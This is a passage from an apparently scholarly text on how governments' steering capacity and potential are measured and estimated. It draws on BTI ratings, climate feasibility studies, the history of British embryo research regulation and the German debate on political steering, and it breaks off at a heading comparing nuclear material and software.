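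Taiwan is a useful example because its government scores highly but also met a clear obstacle in the period. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Taiwan* (2026) covers February 2023 to January 2025. Its ratings for steering capability, and for the neighbouring criterion of resource efficiency, were:

| Criterion | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steering capability | Prioritisation 9, implementation 9, policy learning 10 | 9.33 |
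| Resource efficiency | Efficient use of assets 10, policy coordination 7, anti-corruption policy 9 | 8.67 |

The high scores for steering reflect a professional civil service, advisory committees of scholars and officials, and a government that rarely gives up a priority for short-term advantage. In January 2024 the ruling party lost its majority in parliament. A year later the opposition cut the proposed budget by 6.6%, including money for defence and technology. The assessment period ended that month, and the country report treats the cut as a likely strain on future implementation, so it had little effect on the steering scores, though it helps explain the 7 for policy coordination.

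To get from such ratings to the Governance Index, Bertelsmann Stiftung combines four criteria and multiplies the result by a factor for the difficulty of the country's conditions. The other two criteria are consensus-building and international cooperation. Writing *S*, *R*, *C* and *I* for the four scores and *f*(*D*) for the factor that corresponds to difficulty *D*:

Governance Index = *f*(*D*) × (*S* + *R* + *C* + *I*) / 4

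The steering score thus counts for only a quarter of the average. If Taiwan had received a 7 for implementation instead of a 9, its steering score would have dropped from 9.33 to 8.67, but the average of the four criteria would have dropped by only 0.17. The steering score and its three parts are therefore more informative about steering than the whole index is.

### Adjusting for difficult conditions

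Bertelsmann Stiftung adjusts for difficulty because some governments work under constraints they did not create. The difficulty score has six parts. Experts rate structural constraints (such as extreme poverty or a lack of educated workers), the weakness of civil society and the intensity of social conflict. The other three parts are based on national income per person, a United Nations index of education, and the country's own BTI scores for the rule of law and for "stateness", which includes whether the state controls its territory. On this scale, where 10 is the worst score, Taiwan received 2 for the weakness of its civil society and 3 for conflict.

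In a hypothetical example, two governments each average 6 on the four criteria, but the factor is 0.85 for the one in a rich, peaceful country and 0.95 for the one in a poor, divided country. The first government's index is 5.1 and the second's is 5.7, because the second did equally well in harder circumstances. This adjustment is sensible for judging leaders but poor for estimating steering capacity, which depends on actual conditions. A government without educated workers can do less, however good its leaders are. The unadjusted steering score is a better measure of capacity because the experts who rate implementation already consider what prevented a government from reaching its goals.

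The adjustment can also reward a government for problems it caused. The codebook defines structural constraints as those not caused by the present leaders, but its question about conflict measures only intensity. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Global Findings* reports that, across the same 118 countries, the number of governments that failed to prevent social conflicts from escalating, or made them worse, rose from 44 to 70 over twenty years. A government that stirs up a conflict raises its difficulty score and therefore the factor. It also loses points on a separate question about managing conflict, which reduces the benefit but may not cancel it. Weakening the courts has a similar effect, because a poor score for the rule of law counts as a difficulty.

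### Inputs, reputations and results

Critics have long complained that many capacity indicators record what a government has rather than what it can do. Addison gives the example of the European Commission, which had to judge whether countries in Central and Eastern Europe were ready to join the European Union. Its definitions of administrative capacity listed the structures, staff and management skills that a country needed to apply EU law, but included no thresholds for how much was enough.

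Researchers who rely on inputs can reply that inputs sometimes predict results. Addison reports that Falkner and colleagues (2004) found that shortages of staff and money explained failures to comply with EU law better than earlier political opposition to the law did. Hille and Knill (2006) found that, in countries waiting to join the EU, the strength of the bureaucracy mattered more for implementation than the type of political system. In both studies, governments were applying rules that someone else had written, so the findings are weaker evidence about a government that has to decide which rule would suit an unfamiliar technology.

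Expert ratings come closer to measuring what governments do, but they may reflect a government's reputation. Bertelsmann Stiftung concedes that its survey will always be somewhat subjective. It defends the method by arguing that experts can tell a right that exists in law from one that exists in practice, and that anyone can read the reasons for a score in the country reports. It uses two experts and rounds of comparison to try to correct for individual bias.

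These safeguards probably work better against one expert's unusual opinion than against an opinion most experts share. The second expert gives their own ratings but works from the first expert's report. The codebook also tells experts to compare their ratings with the country's earlier ones, which makes the series more consistent but may also make it slower to reflect real changes. Experts must consult statistics such as inflation rates or education spending for 11 of the 49 questions, but the codebook lists no statistics for the three steering questions.

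Agreement between indices is not much of a check either, since some of them share data. The *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, published by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, takes its measures of strategic capacity from the BTI and the Sustainable Governance Indicators. A country may therefore do well in both the BTI and the Blavatnik Index because of the same expert ratings. To avoid circular ratings, the Bertelsmann Stiftung tells its experts not to base their corruption ratings on the Corruption Perceptions Index, because Transparency International, which produces that index, uses the BTI's corruption ratings as a source.

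Addison also warns of the circularity that led Lindvall and Teorell to prefer measuring resources, and the BTI's implementation question can have the same problem. If experts give a government 9 because it achieved its goals, the 9 can't explain why it achieved them. In the terms used here, the question measures performance. The score also depends on what the government promised, so a cautious government with easy goals may outscore an ambitious one that achieved more.

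According to Addison, the concept of capacity can still help researchers separate the public administration's contribution to a result from everyone else's, provided they define and measure it carefully. One precaution is to measure capacity by something other than the outcome they want to explain. Addison describes a project by Ingraham and Donahue (2000) that rated how well American governments manage money, staff, infrastructure and information technology. An analyst could compare such ratings with how well a particular programme worked, and might find no connection.

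### Whole countries and good purposes

A single score for a country also hides differences between policy fields. According to the BTI's codebook, determination and capacity may vary between ministries. Experts are asked to name the parts of government that drive reform and those that resist it, but they still have to give one number. In Taiwan, a series of serious data breaches led parliament to amend the data protection law in May 2023 and provide for an independent data protection agency. Bertelsmann Stiftung cites this as evidence of policy learning, for which Taiwan received the full 10. But the amendment had not taken effect by the end of January 2025, twenty months later. This delay is more useful than the score for judging what Taiwan could do about data breaches at that date.

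The obvious alternative to national averages is to measure smaller units. Ingraham and Donahue's project examined cities, states and federal agencies, and separated the functions that every bureaucracy needs, such as managing staff and money, from those specific to a particular policy. The nine cells can describe a single agency, and the five elements can describe a network with a single task. Such studies cost more and are harder to compare, so researchers ranking 137 countries will usually settle for national averages.

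Indicators may also mix ability with good purposes. Mukherjee and colleagues criticise the literature for tending to assume benevolent governments, although politicians can use the same skills to enrich themselves or to produce "placebo policies" that look like action but leave the problem untouched. Mayntz found a similar bias in steering theory. Under the BTI's rules, experts give lower scores for prioritisation, implementation and learning if these serve clientelism or the preservation of power. A regime that is very good at suppressing its opponents therefore gets a low score for steering capability, even though it can clearly steer.

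That rule complicates one of the foundation's main conclusions. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Transformation Index BTI 2026* (2026) reports that functioning democracies show stronger steering capability than other states. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because autocracies are more likely to lose points for steering towards the wrong ends. A press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, offers firmer evidence of a real difference. Only eight of the 77 autocracies reach the democracies' average for resource efficiency, and the codebook has no rule about self-serving goals under that heading. However, one of the three questions under resource efficiency concerns corruption, and countries earn credit there for safeguards such as public access to information, which autocracies often restrict. The comparison does not show what an autocracy could do about a particular problem,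 such as unsafe products, if it decided to act.

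## Estimating what governments could steer under changed conditions

Indicators such as staff numbers and expert ratings describe governments as they are. Steering potential is what a government could steer under conditions that do not exist yet, so nobody can observe it. Even a successful reform does not fully show a government's potential, because another reform might have achieved more for the same money. Analysts have to infer potential from governments that already do better, similar changes in the past, measured limits on how fast societies change, or the history and surroundings of the government itself.

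### Comparison with the best performer

The simplest way to estimate a government's steering potential is to compare it with a government that achieves more. The analyst needs a common measure of the outcome, the other government's record, and facts about the conditions in which both work. The analyst first measures the gap between the two, then works out which of its causes the weaker government could remove by the deadline. Only the part of the gap due to those causes counts towards its potential.

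Suppose inspectors in a neighbouring country each complete eight product reviews a year, while the four inspectors in the earlier example each complete five. At the neighbour's rate, the four inspectors would review 32 of the 40 products on their market, or 80%. But if two of the three extra reviews are possible only because the neighbour's products are simpler, better management can add just one review per inspector, and the agency could complete 24 reviews, or 60% of the market.

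Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, compare an official scenario for Australia's main electricity grid, which replaces coal with solar and wind power, with the fastest past declines elsewhere. Until 2029, Australian coal power would decline about as fast as British coal power did between 1988 and 1998. From 2029 to 2040, the pace would resemble that of British coal power between 2007 and 2017 and French oil-fired power between 1974 and 1984. However, the British decline stalled for some years between the two periods, and demand for electricity was shrinking during the later one. France replaced its oil mainly with nuclear power. The Australian scenario includes neither falling demand nor nuclear power, so these precedents show that such speeds are possible but are weaker evidence that Australia could reach them in the way it plans.

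An estimate of steering potential based on the best-performing government may be too high, because analysts choose that government for its result, which may be partly luck. The estimate may also be too low, because even the best performer may fall far short of what it could do. For a new technology, no government may have achieved much yet, so the best available record could be close to zero.

### Historical analogues

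An official asked how long a reform will take usually thinks through its stages and likely obstacles. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo called this the inside view. Someone taking the outside view ignores the details of the case and looks up how similar undertakings turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to be realistic if people applied both with equal skill. Most people nevertheless prefer the inside view.

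Jewell and Cherp turn the outside view into a five-step procedure. The analyst first defines the proposed change, including its scale, place and timing, and then collects past cases of the same kind of change. Next, the analyst measures all the cases with a common metric, such as share of a country's electricity supply. The analyst then plots the results in a "feasibility space", often against conditions that probably influenced them, such as the size of the country's electricity system. Finally, the analyst places the proposed change on the plot and considers how it differs from the past cases, which brings back part of the inside view.

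One of the studies they describe applied this to the decline of coal, oil and gas in electricity generation. It covered systems that supply more than 100 terawatt-hours a year and counted declines of more than 5% of total supply within ten years. It excluded declines caused by war or economic collapse, since no climate plan relies on either. The researchers then divided the plot into zones with many, few and no precedents. A plan in the zone with no precedents could still be possible, but its proponents have to explain why the decline would be faster than any before it.

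The estimate depends on which past cases the analyst includes. Strict selection rules leave too few cases for statistics, while looser ones bring in cases of doubtful relevance. A study of the European Union's plans for hydrogen used technologies as varied as nuclear weapons, smartphones and solar power. It separated those that governments had deployed in an emergency from the rest because the two groups grew at different speeds.

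Critics say that such comparisons do not explain why past changes happened. For example, the use of coal and oil to generate electricity fell quickly in France, Japan and Sweden in the 1970s and 1980s. Oil crises, state-owned power companies and the rapid expansion of nuclear power could all have contributed, and the study of fossil fuel decline did not establish which mattered most. Critics also say that the future will differ from the past, for example because climate policies will be stronger. Jewell and Cherp reply that strong policies, falling costs and resistance from vested interests also shaped past changes. Their reply covers forces that have operated before, but not unprecedented ones, whose effects would not appear in the historical record.

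Steering potential is also difficult to estimate from past cases because many of the governments involved were not trying very hard. The average of those cases is a sensible guide to what will probably happen, but the fastest ones are better evidence of what a determined government could achieve.

### Feasibility studies

Climate researchers have gone furthest in turning such evidence into explicit limits. They use integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy use, land and the climate, to find combinations of technologies that would meet a temperature target. These models can easily produce solutions that require faster change than any government has ever managed, so feasibility studies check the solutions against outside evidence.

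In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, an earlier article about limiting global warming to 1.5°C, Jewell and Cherp organise the check around three questions from the political philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith: feasible what, feasible when and where, and feasible for whom? The temperature target first has to become a list of actions, such as closing coal power stations. Each action then places burdens on a particular country, including expense, lost votes and less secure energy supplies. Somebody in that country also needs the capacity to bear these burdens, including money to compensate the losers and the ability to see a policy through against powerful interests.

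Whether a government can phase out coal depends on both the costs and its capacity to bear them. The countries, cities and states in the Powering Past Coal Alliance have promised to phase out coal power that lacks carbon capture. Its members mostly have power stations more than 35 years old, get less than 20% of their electricity from coal, and have high incomes and relatively transparent governments. In China, which has almost half the world's coal power, the stations were on average 12 years old and supplied about 70% of the country's electricity. Jewell and Cherp report that the members' promises would avoid less than 1% of the emissions that existing coal stations were on course to produce. Germany depended heavily on coal, but its government had enough capacity to accept high costs. It negotiated an exit and committed at least €40 billion to the affected communities.

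Plotting countries by cost and capacity shows a boundary between those that have pledged to phase out coal power and those that have not, which Jewell and Cherp call a feasibility frontier. The frontier moves over time as old power stations wear out, alternatives become cheaper and governments learn. Jewell and Cherp expect widely used solutions such as renewable energy to become feasible at the necessary scale in most countries eventually, but almost certainly not within one or two decades, which is too late to avoid overshooting 1.5°C. A country can therefore have enough steering potential to meet a target for 2050 but not one for 2030.

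Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, turned past rates of change into numerical limits. They worked in four steps. First they chose five kinds of constraint: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. For these they selected 24 indicators, most of which measure change over a decade. They then set two thresholds for each indicator, above which a scenario raises medium or high concern. Finally they combined the results across indicators and decades. Some of their thresholds are:

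| Change within ten years | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in wind power's share of electricity | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Rise in nuclear power's share of electricity | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Rise in the share of coal power with carbon capture | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Fall in total energy demand | 10% | 20% |
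| Share of coal power retired early | 20% | 50% |
| Loss of national income compared with no climate policy | 5% | 10% |

A scenario in which wind power grows from 15% to 40% of a region's electricity in ten years, a rise of 25 percentage points, rates as a high concern. A policy brief from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria defines the levels. Low concern means researchers have documented such a change, medium means one could plausibly extrapolate to it from current knowledge, and high means the pace is unprecedented and speculative.

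The evidence behind the thresholds varies. There are records of how fast countries have expanded wind power, but Brutschin and colleagues had to rely on analogies and related studies for carbon capture, which has hardly any record. They used government spending during the COVID-19 pandemic to set the limit on lost income. Because nuclear power and carbon capture come in a few large units, their limits are stricter than those for wind and solar, which come in many small ones.

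The institutional indicator comes closest to measuring steering capacity. It compares how fast a scenario requires a region to cut emissions with how well governed the region will probably be by then. Concern is rated high if the region's governance score is below 0.6 and its emissions per person have to fall by more than 20% in a decade. When Brutschin and colleagues applied the method to scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, institutional constraints were the main problem, while technology raised no major concerns. The institutional concerns were fairly modest in the rich countries of the OECD but serious around mid-century in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and in a group of countries that includes Russia. Scenarios in which the world delayed action raised more concern overall than those in which it began in 2020.

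*Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, 2024) builds limits of this kind into the models. With these limits, the highest achievable likelihood of keeping warming to 1.6°C falls to between 10% and 50%, according to a summary by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The range is wide because limits on what governments can do strongly affect the result, and nobody knows them precisely.

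Readers can easily trust feasibility studies too much because they produce numbers. Jewell and Cherp point out that a good threshold has to capture everything that drives or blocks a change, and researchers rarely know all of it. Combining indicators also involves choices that readers may not notice. Brutschin and colleagues use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that a good score on one dimension compensates less for a bad one on another. This works if bad results get low numbers, but the effect is reversed if high concern gets the highest number. If 3 marks high concern, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a geometric mean of about 1.3, so the one serious problem counts for less. Brutschin and colleagues did publish an online tool that lets anyone change the thresholds, and they present the results as a map of concerns rather than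 a verdict on feasibility.

The analyst must also decide whose choices to treat as free. Jewell and Cherp discuss a study of carbon prices in the United States in which Jesse Jenkins assumes that politicians can set any price but takes the resistance of businesses and households as given. He found that the highest price these groups would tolerate was about a hundredth of the estimated damage from the emissions. An estimate of steering potential must likewise separate the actors whose choices it treats as free from those whose consent it treats as a condition.

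### Mapping a government's path and context

The three methods so far compare a government with others. Evolutionary governance theory, which Van Assche, Beunen and others developed, starts from the view that each governance system's possibilities for steering come out of its own history. Beunen and Van Assche (2021) say in *Steering in Governance* that understanding these possibilities requires path mapping, which traces how the system became what it is, and context mapping, which covers the surroundings it depends on. Both use laws, archives and interviews more than statistics.

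Van Assche and colleagues distinguish four kinds of dependency that a map should include:

- Path dependencies are legacies of the past. The inspectors' agency may have a lawyer sign every review because it once lost a court case.
- Interdependencies are present relations between organisations and rules. The agency can stop imports only if the customs service cooperates.
- Goal dependencies are the effects of plans and expectations. An announced target changes what officials and manufacturers do before anyone meets it.
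- Material dependencies come from the physical world, for example when the only suitable test laboratory is far from the factories.

The analyst then asks whether each dependency blocks the desired change or could help it. The lawyer's signature slows the reviews, but it may also make them hold up in court. If so, the government could let approved private laboratories do the testing and keep the signature as the step that gives their results legal force. Removing the signature to save time might destroy the agency's main asset. Van Assche and colleagues argue that dependencies often create opportunities like this, and that good steering manages them without trying to remove them all.

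A context map would include how people usually respond to rules. Beunen and Van Assche observe that a new rule is more likely to work where people tend to follow government rules than where they are used to getting round them. Two governments with the same law, staff and money could therefore have very different steering potential. Confidence also matters, since steering often works partly because people believe it will. In their account, exaggerated hopes for the welfare state ended in disappointment, which made later attempts at steering harder.

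Mapping can reveal possibilities that a comparison would miss, but it does not produce a numerical estimate, and two careful analysts may draw different maps. Van Assche and colleagues regard steering as more of an art than a science and reject any general formula for it. They note that people sometimes recognise only in hindsight the point where a path changed. Insiders know the informal rules but share the system's blind spots, while outsiders can notice the blind spots but don't know the rules, so a map drawn by both is probably better. An analyst can combine mapping with the other methods and use it to judge whether a foreign record or a past case applies.

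### British embryo research, 1978 to 1991

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. In IVF, an egg is fertilised outside the body and the embryo is then placed in the womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards, the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe and the embryologist Jean Purdy had developed the technique largely with private money, after the Medical Research Council, Britain's main public funder of medical research, turned down an application from Edwards and Steptoe in 1971. The state's capacity to steer this research was limited at the time. Withholding public funds had not stopped the work, and no statute restricted how long scientists could keep a human embryo alive outside the body or what they could do to it.

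Expertise and institutions began to change in 1982, when the Medical Research Council published conditions under which it would support embryo research and the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. The Warnock report, published in July 1984, recommended a law creating an authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research. It also recommended a ban on keeping embryos alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, shortly before the primitive streak, the first trace of the body's axis, appears. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research.

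In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed because its opponents used up the available time. The next month, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved research projects along the lines Warnock had recommended. It had no legal power to close a laboratory, but it gave British officials and scientists several years of practice with licensing before any law required it.

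Political agreement came last. In 1987 the government published its plans for legislation but left the central question open, drafting one clause that would ban embryo research and another that would allow it under licence. Scientists and patients campaigned for research, and in April 1990 a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid inherited diseases. Days later, the Commons voted for licensed research by 364 to 193, as the House of Lords had already done by 234 to 80. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. It made unlicensed embryo research a crime, set the 14-day limit and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which took over licensing in August 1991.

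By then the British state had the capacity, which it had lacked in 1978, to inspect every laboratory that worked on human embryos, refuse a project or withdraw a licence. The 14-day limit made little difference at first, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. It began to matter in 2016, when researchers in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments to respect it.

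### What an estimate made in 1980 could have got right

An analyst in 1980 would have found no leading country to copy, since the first statute on embryo research was not passed until 1984, in the Australian state of Victoria. But in 1979 an ethics board advising the American health department had accepted research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, under certain conditions. Britain later adopted the same limit.

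British history offered two analogues for regulating embryo research. The first was experiments on living animals, which scientists had needed a licence to perform since 1876, so the state had long experience of licensing research that many people found morally troubling. The second was genetic engineering. Leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments in 1974, a British advisory group was reviewing proposals by the end of 1976, and regulations made notification compulsory in 1978. On the same timetable, binding rules for embryo research would have arrived in 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth, but they took more than twelve years. The rules on genetic engineering concerned safety at work, and ministers could issue them under an existing law. Embryo research needed a new Act, on a question that divided MPs in much the same way as abortion. An analyst who had considered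 law and politics as well as science would have expected regulation to take longer.

Costs and capacities were more encouraging. Only a few teams could do the work, and they needed specialised laboratories and registered doctors, so inspectors could have found them easily and cheaply. The main difficulty was political. Mapping the government's path would have shown that British medicine had a strong habit of regulating itself. This looked like an obstacle to a law, but it later opened the way for one, because the professions' own licensing body tested the system that Parliament adopted.

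Someone in 1980 could therefore have correctly predicted that the state would be able to control embryo research within ten or fifteen years, and that this would need a statute but would not cost much. Predicting control would have been safer than predicting licensed research, because Powell's supporters and opponents both wanted a law and a victory for either would have ended the lack of regulation. Nobody in 1980 could have known which side would win, or that a new embryo test would appear just before the vote. In the spring of 1985, after the Commons had backed Powell, the prospects for licensed research probably looked worse than they had five years earlier.

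The case is also subject to selection bias, as are the other methods. It is well known because it ended in a law, and anyone who studies only cases where steering potential became capacity will conclude that potential usually becomes capacity.

### Testing a claim of potential

Later events can contradict a claim of potential if, like a claim of capacity, it names its outcome, conditions, deadline and cost. A bare statement such as "Britain could regulate embryo research" can never be shown to be wrong. If Britain regulates the research, the potential was there. If it does not, the person who made the claim can say that the government could have done it but did not try.

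The analyst in 1980 could have written: "If the government introduces a licensing bill and gives it enough parliamentary time, every laboratory doing research on human embryos will hold a public licence within three years, and the licensing body will need no more than 50 staff." This forecast has an outcome that an inspector can count (the share of laboratories with a licence), a condition (a government bill with enough time), a staffing limit, and a deadline that runs from the day the condition is met. The government actually introduced its bill in November 1989, and the authority began licensing 21 months later, in August 1991. Someone checking at the end of 1992 would have found the deadline met and could have compared the authority's staff with the limit.

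The claim passes the check if the conditions held and the outcome followed. If the conditions held but the outcome did not follow, the claim was wrong. If the conditions never held, the claim is untested and should not count as a success. In 1985 the British claim would have been untested, since the government had not introduced a bill.

Analysts who claim potential usually also claim that the government could bring the conditions about, which needs a separate test. The analyst might have added that a government willing to spend one session of Parliament on the subject could win a majority for the bill. That would have been wrong if ministers had introduced the bill, given it a whole session and lost. If they never introduced it, nobody could tell whether the claim was true, and the sceptic would be right about that part.

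Other claims set an upper limit on what governments could do, and a single case can be enough to refute them. Jewell and Cherp report that countries have generally needed political stability and an economy of more than $50 billion to introduce nuclear power. Pakistan built a nuclear power station with an economy of $13 billion, soon after a violent change of regime, because India's nuclear weapons programme gave it a strong motive. This case refutes any claim that a country in those conditions could not do so. Jewell and Cherp treat such limits as soft, meaning that they make an outcome less likely without ruling it out.

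No single result can refute a claim about likelihood, so testing such claims takes many cases. Suppose an analyst makes ten claims and gives each a 70% chance of coming true if its conditions are met. If the conditions are met in all ten cases, about seven claims should come true. If only two do, the analyst's method is too optimistic. This test is only useful if the analyst writes the claims down beforehand and someone else checks them, because it is easy afterwards to redefine the outcome or find a condition that was not quite met.

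A successful check also does not show how much of the outcome the government caused. By the late 1980s British embryo laboratories were already following the Voluntary Licensing Authority's guidelines, so many would probably have complied with most of the rules without the Act. A fair check would compare the result with what the voluntary system could have achieved, including in a laboratory that refused to take part.

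## What makes a technology and its makers steerable

Once Parliament had passed a law, British inspectors could control embryo research fairly easily, because only a few specialised laboratories could do the work. Other technologies are much harder to control, even for a powerful government. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, but copies of PGP soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a newer version from books of printed code, which the export rules did not cover.

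The American government had money, skilled codebreakers and a law with criminal penalties. More staff would hardly have helped, because anyone with a computer could copy the program. In the notation used earlier, the target's structure is one of the conditions *c*, and it can keep the effect of every available policy small. In the 1980s, German theorists disagreed about whether such limits apply to some targets or all of them.

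### Luhmann's case against steering

Luhmann says in *Politische Steuerung* (2020, a reprint of an older essay) that it makes little sense to ask whether a society or an economy can be steered. He writes that the answer would certainly be no, but only because the question is wrongly put.

His argument starts from the division of modern society into systems such as politics, the economy, law and science, each doing a job that no other system can take over. In Luhmann's theory these systems consist of communications, not people. Each system sorts its communications by a code with two values, such as legal or illegal in law, paying or not paying in the economy, and holding or not holding power in politics. A communication can connect only to others in the same code, so a political decision has no direct meaning in the economy. It reaches the economy as an "irritation", a disturbance that the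 economy processes in its own terms.

Luhmann concluded that the political system can steer only itself. He accepted that political decisions have enormous effects on the rest of society, but he did not count these effects as steering, because politics does not determine what they will be. For example, he expected that pressure to deal with pollution would lead to speeches in politics, higher prices in the economy and new research projects in science. He allowed that a government can make one option more attractive to firms than another, for instance by putting a price on pollution, but each firm would still decide by its own calculation, and some might go bankrupt.

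Under the definition of steering capacity used here, a pollution charge that causes firms to pollute less counts as an effect of government, whatever code the firms use to interpret it. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "steering" means. Luhmann's stronger claim is that a government can bring about the effect it intended only by luck.

### The reply from Scharpf and Mayntz

Scharpf debated Luhmann at a congress of German political scientists in September 1988. *Politische Steuerung und politische Institutionen* (Scharpf 1989), the published version of his contribution, begins with counterexamples to the claim that steering is impossible. Oil companies protested but sold unleaded petrol when environmental policy required it. Schools introduced the "new mathematics" after political intervention and later dropped it. Scharpf admitted that he had chosen trivial cases, because Luhmann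 had never drawn a clear line between steering another system and merely influencing it. The cases refute the claim, but they do not show how often steering succeeds.

Scharpf then disputed the premise that systems cannot communicate. Even if each code works only within its own system, he argued, the people and organisations that communicate belong to several systems at once. Companies have legal departments, and large research organisations have a commercial director as well as a scientific one. Such organisations can translate a legal rule into costs, and a government can often predict how they will do so. As Scharpf put it, one need not speculate in currencies to guess how speculators will react to a decision.

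Mayntz made a similar point about science in a 1987 essay, reprinted in *Soziale Dynamik und politische Steuerung* (Mayntz 1997). Scientific papers prompt other papers, but researchers write them, and governments affect which ones they can write by offering or withholding money. Steering, as she defines it, only redirects a system that already runs by itself, so the system's self-reproduction is no obstacle to steering it.

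Luhmann argued that anyone who pursues a purpose does so against the rest of the world, with its billions of other actors, and cannot expect the result they had in mind. Scharpf replied that a government seldom steers alone. Several organisations each hold part of the necessary resources and take one another's likely behaviour into account. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, shows that such situations often have predictable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The parties can foresee this outcome, and a government can change the rewards that lead to it. Scharpf's reply works best where the analyst knows who the actors are and what they want, which is often unclear with a new technology.

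Scharpf thought Luhmann had overestimated how hard it is to move the targets and underestimated how hard it is for a government to act as one. Whether a government can act as one depends on its institutions, and which institutions matter depends on the policy. In *Plädoyer für einen aufgeklärten Institutionalismus*, an essay in the same collection, Scharpf illustrates this with economic policy after the mid-1970s. A government that put full employment first needed unions that could hold wages down, because otherwise its spending fed inflation, while one that put stable prices first could rely on its budget and the central bank and hardly needed the unions' cooperation.

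In a later lecture, *Politische Steuerung – Heute?*, Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) concede that national governments steer their economies less precisely than they did thirty years earlier, and that their own findings have to this extent moved closer to Luhmann's. Unlike him, they attribute the change to governments' own decisions to abolish capital controls and lower trade barriers, which let investors and companies choose between countries. Foreign trade and investment had peaked just before the First World War, then collapsed, and regained that level only at the end of the 1980s. Mayntz and Scharpf also note that countries facing the same world economy achieved very different results, which is hard to explain if politics has no influence.

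The evidence favours Scharpf and Mayntz's view that steering is possible. Luhmann's theory is still useful for anticipating how it can go wrong, since a firm that receives a safety rule will probably ask first what compliance costs and how little the law will accept.

### Steering by irritation

In *Irritation Design* (2021), the sociologist Marc Mölders tries to keep both Luhmann's premise and the idea of steering. He accepts that no message passes from one system to another unchanged and that outsiders can only irritate a system. Most irritations go unnoticed, but some are much harder to ignore than others. He calls the work of making them hard to ignore irritation design.

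A sender can adjust the content, channel and timing of a message. The content should make sense in the recipient's terms. The Markup, an organisation that investigates technology companies, gives American lawmakers a few concrete cases of wrongdoing because lawmakers can do little with a huge dataset. The channel should be one the recipient consults when unsure, such as a legal journal for a judge or a small local newspaper for a member of parliament. Repetition also helps, so journalists with a large leak may publish it in instalments to keep the subject in the news. A regulator could likewise explain a new safety rule to a company's directors as a risk to sales, shortly before they set the annual budget.

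Mölders includes journalists and campaigners among those who steer, so his concept is wider than the one used here. He includes them because companies can escape national law by settling elsewhere, but public criticism can follow them. He illustrates the concept with examples and does not measure how much difference the design of a message makes. Research cited by Mayntz and Scharpf offers some independent support. It found that financial incentives influenced companies' decisions considerably more when governments combined them with persuasion. Mölders also sees a danger in his own proposal, which is that very little may change if everyone expects and prepares for everyone else's attempts at control.

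### Seven properties of the target

In 1987 Mayntz thought that existing theory was not enough to identify, in general, which features make a field steerable. The seven properties below are therefore a working list. Four come mainly from her work and Scharpf's, and the other three (visibility, scarce inputs and ease of copying) matter especially for technologies.

The number and size of the actors determine how much attention a government can give each one. The four inspectors in the earlier example, who together can make 20 visits a year, could visit each of 20 factories annually. If 2,000 workshops made the same product, each could expect a visit once a century. The government would then need an instrument that works without direct contact with each workshop, as a petrol tax does for scattered households.

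How well a field is organised affects whether anyone can speak and make promises for it. According to Mayntz, organised groups behave more predictably than scattered individuals and can warn officials about side effects. But she also reports a dilemma described by Franz Traxler and Georg Vobruba, in which organised groups readily accept measures that solve little and resist those that would solve the problem. Officials also have to deal with the right organisations, since a ministry that negotiates with research institutes may have little influence on a discipline whose direction depends on informal networks of specialists.

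An activity is visible if officials can find it without the help of the people doing it. A chemical plant needs a large site and releases substances that instruments can detect. Someone writing a program at home gives no such signs, so the government has to rely on voluntary reports, informants or intercepted messages. Better instruments or a duty to report can make a hidden activity more visible.

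If a technology needs a scarce input, a government can control the supply of that input instead of regulating the users. This works best when a few producers make the input and nothing can replace it, as with the specialised chips used for frontier AI. But a restriction also gives users a reason to look for substitutes, so the control may weaken over time.

A single failure does more damage when a technology is easy to copy. A thief can copy a stolen file and give it to everyone, but cannot copy a stolen kilogram of rare material. Suppose 100 organisations hold a secret file and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

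Firms' ability to move abroad weakens any rule that raises their costs. Scharpf explains that until the 1970s a government could often bind all the competitors in its national market, so none lost business by complying. In an international market, the same rule puts domestic firms at a disadvantage. He thought governments could regain control only by building effective powers above the national level, for instance in Europe. A government with a large market can also regulate what firms sell there, wherever they produce it.

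Dependence on the state gives officials something to offer or withhold. Scharpf uses the term "state-parasitic sectors" for those that live more on public money or legal privileges than on sales to customers. His examples are education, health care, much of science, and parts of the economy such as energy and agriculture. Governments often fail to steer these sectors too, mostly, he argues, because of divisions within government and relations among the organisations in the sector. A government can also be the dependent party when it cannot do without a supplier.

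### Nuclear material and software compared

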